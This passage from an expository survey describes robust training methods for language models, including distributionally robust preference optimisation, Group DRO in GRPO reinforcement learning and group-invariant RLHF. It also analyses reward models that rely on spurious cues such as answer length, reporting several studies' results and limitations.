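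Other researchers have varied the uncertainty set. Xu and colleagues mention parallel work that uses total variation, which for two sets of group shares is half the sum of the absolute differences. *TPO* (2026) applies total variation to the groups and places Wasserstein balls around the prompts and the preferences within each group, much as Konti and colleagues did for classifiers. With a radius of 0.1 around a 70:30 split, the shares can range from 60:40 to 80:20. Limiting the shares in this way is less cautious than preparing for any mixture, but the user has to decide how far they might move. According to *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers have extended the worst-case approach to REBEL, another method of preference training.

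### Difficulty levels in reinforcement learning

Developers also train language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an attempt's advantage is the difference between its reward and the average reward for that problem, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. If one of four attempts succeeds, its advantage is 1.73 and the others get −0.58. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to training.

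In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) add Group DRO to this process. They sort the problems into groups, each spanning 10 percentage points, by how often at least one of eight attempts has recently succeeded, and move problems between groups as the model improves. Their first method, Prompt-GDRO, multiplies the advantages in each group by a weight that grows exponentially with the group's recent average loss.

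The second method, Rollout-GDRO, varies the number of attempts per problem while keeping the average at four. In theory, the best number for each group is proportional to the square root of the variance of its learning signal. If two equally common groups have variances of 1 and 9, the best allocation is two attempts per problem for the first and six for the second. This lowers the average noise to 1.0, from 1.25 with four attempts per problem in both groups.

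The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3 on about 14,100 mathematics problems and tested them mainly on other mathematics benchmarks. The table shows how often at least one of eight attempts was correct.

| Model size | GRPO (%) | Prompt-GDRO (%) | Rollout-GDRO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

Gains of 5 to 7 points at every size are encouraging, but they come from the best checkpoint of each run and are reported without the variation between runs. No run combined the two methods.

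It is less clear that Prompt-GDRO protects the hardest problems, because the loss that sets its weights isn't the error rate. Advantages average zero for each problem, so by the paper's formulas, the loss after each new set of attempts starts as only a penalty for moving away from the original model, however often the attempts succeed. Late in training, the weight had shifted to problems with a recent success rate between 60% and 90%. A worst-case objective based on errors would favour problems with a success rate near zero, which often give the model nothing to learn from. Prompt-GDRO may work by concentrating on problems at a useful level of difficulty.

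In a small study on the MATH benchmark, the researchers measured accuracy on the worst group directly. It was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with Group DRO on fixed classes of problem, and 39.6% with their method.

### Equal rewards across inferred groups

Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, bring the idea of invariance into preference training. Like EIIL, their method infers groups instead of asking for labels, and like V-REx, it penalises variance between them. A classifier divides the model's answers into two groups whose average returns (total rewards) differ as much as possible. The language model then learns to maximise

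$$\text{average return} - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1, R_2),$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the average returns of the groups. The classifier and the language model update in turn. The method also relaxes the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model on answers that seem to belong to the low-return group, so that the model can explore more there.

Zheng and colleagues trained a new model from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and compared it with versions of Llama 2 trained by fine-tuning on example answers, by DPO, and by PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with and without the usual penalty. On helpfulness prompts, human judges preferred the new model's answers to those of PPO with the penalty in 28.5% of cases, preferred PPO's in 10.8% and called the rest ties. The new model's lead was smaller against DPO on prompts about harmful topics, where it won 30.5% of comparisons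 and lost 26.5%.

The next table gives wins and losses against PPO with the penalty after removing each part of the method, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Version | Harmful topics (%) | Helpfulness (%) | Summaries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 40.4 / 25.9 | 29.5 / 6.7 | 34.1 / 17.7 |
| Without the variance penalty | 31.1 / 30.1 | 23.4 / 19.5 | 29.3 / 24.4 |
| Without the adaptive penalty | 35.2 / 28.5 | 24.6 / 9.2 | 31.3 / 22.9 |

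Most of the lead disappears without the variance penalty. On prompts and articles from other sources, the new model's share of wins rose in most comparisons. Its most striking improvement was a fall in losses on summaries from 32.2% to 12.8%, but this was against PPO without the usual penalty, a weak baseline because its training was unstable.

However, equal returns are not the same as invariance. The inferred groups separated easy cases from difficult ones, and the penalty, like that of V-REx, can reward lowering the easy group's return. With returns of 2 and 4 and $\lambda = 1$, the objective is $3 - 1 = 2$. If the higher return falls to 3.5, the objective rises to $2.75 - 0.56 = 2.19$. The method is therefore closer to worst-group training than to IRM, and its results don't show that the model stopped using any particular spurious feature.

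### Reward models that ignore length

Answer length is a more concrete example of a spurious feature. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) examines three datasets of preferences between answers about images. The preferred answer was the longer one in 31.5% of cases in one dataset, 59.8% in another and 67.8% in the third. In principle, IRM could use these datasets as environments, because no single weight on length suits all three. The study addresses the wider problem of reward models that rely on textual cues instead of the image.

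*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) sets a stricter standard, counterfactual invariance. A reward model $r$ meets it for length if

$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z')) \quad \text{for all lengths } z \text{ and } z',$$

where $T(z)$ is the prompt and answer as they would have been if the answer had length $z$. IRM would keep length if its relation to preference were the same in every training environment, whereas this condition excludes it in any case.

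*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) sorted preferred answers to mathematics problems by length and found that one reward model's average reward hardly changed, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across lengths. These answers came from the same distribution as the training data, so the test doesn't show how the model behaves after a distribution shift.

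Ignoring length can also make a reward model worse, because some questions need a long answer. Length is partly spurious and partly a sign of quality, and a rule that removes its influence everywhere can't separate the two. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments with two common remedies, balancing the data by length and splitting the reward into a quality part and a length part. Both weakened the link between reward and length, but overall accuracy fell, and the failure rate more than doubled on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer.

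Length is only one of many biases in reward models, which can also favour confident answers, answers that agree with the user, or answers in a particular position in the comparison. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) notes that most earlier remedies address a single bias that researchers had to identify first. Choosing groups requires the same knowledge.

Corrections may also fail on new data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) applied a correction for length to several reward models and tested them on a benchmark outside the data used to develop the correction. For one model with 8 billion parameters, the rank correlation between reward and length rose from 0.37 to 0.44. For two others of the same size, the correction made no significant difference.
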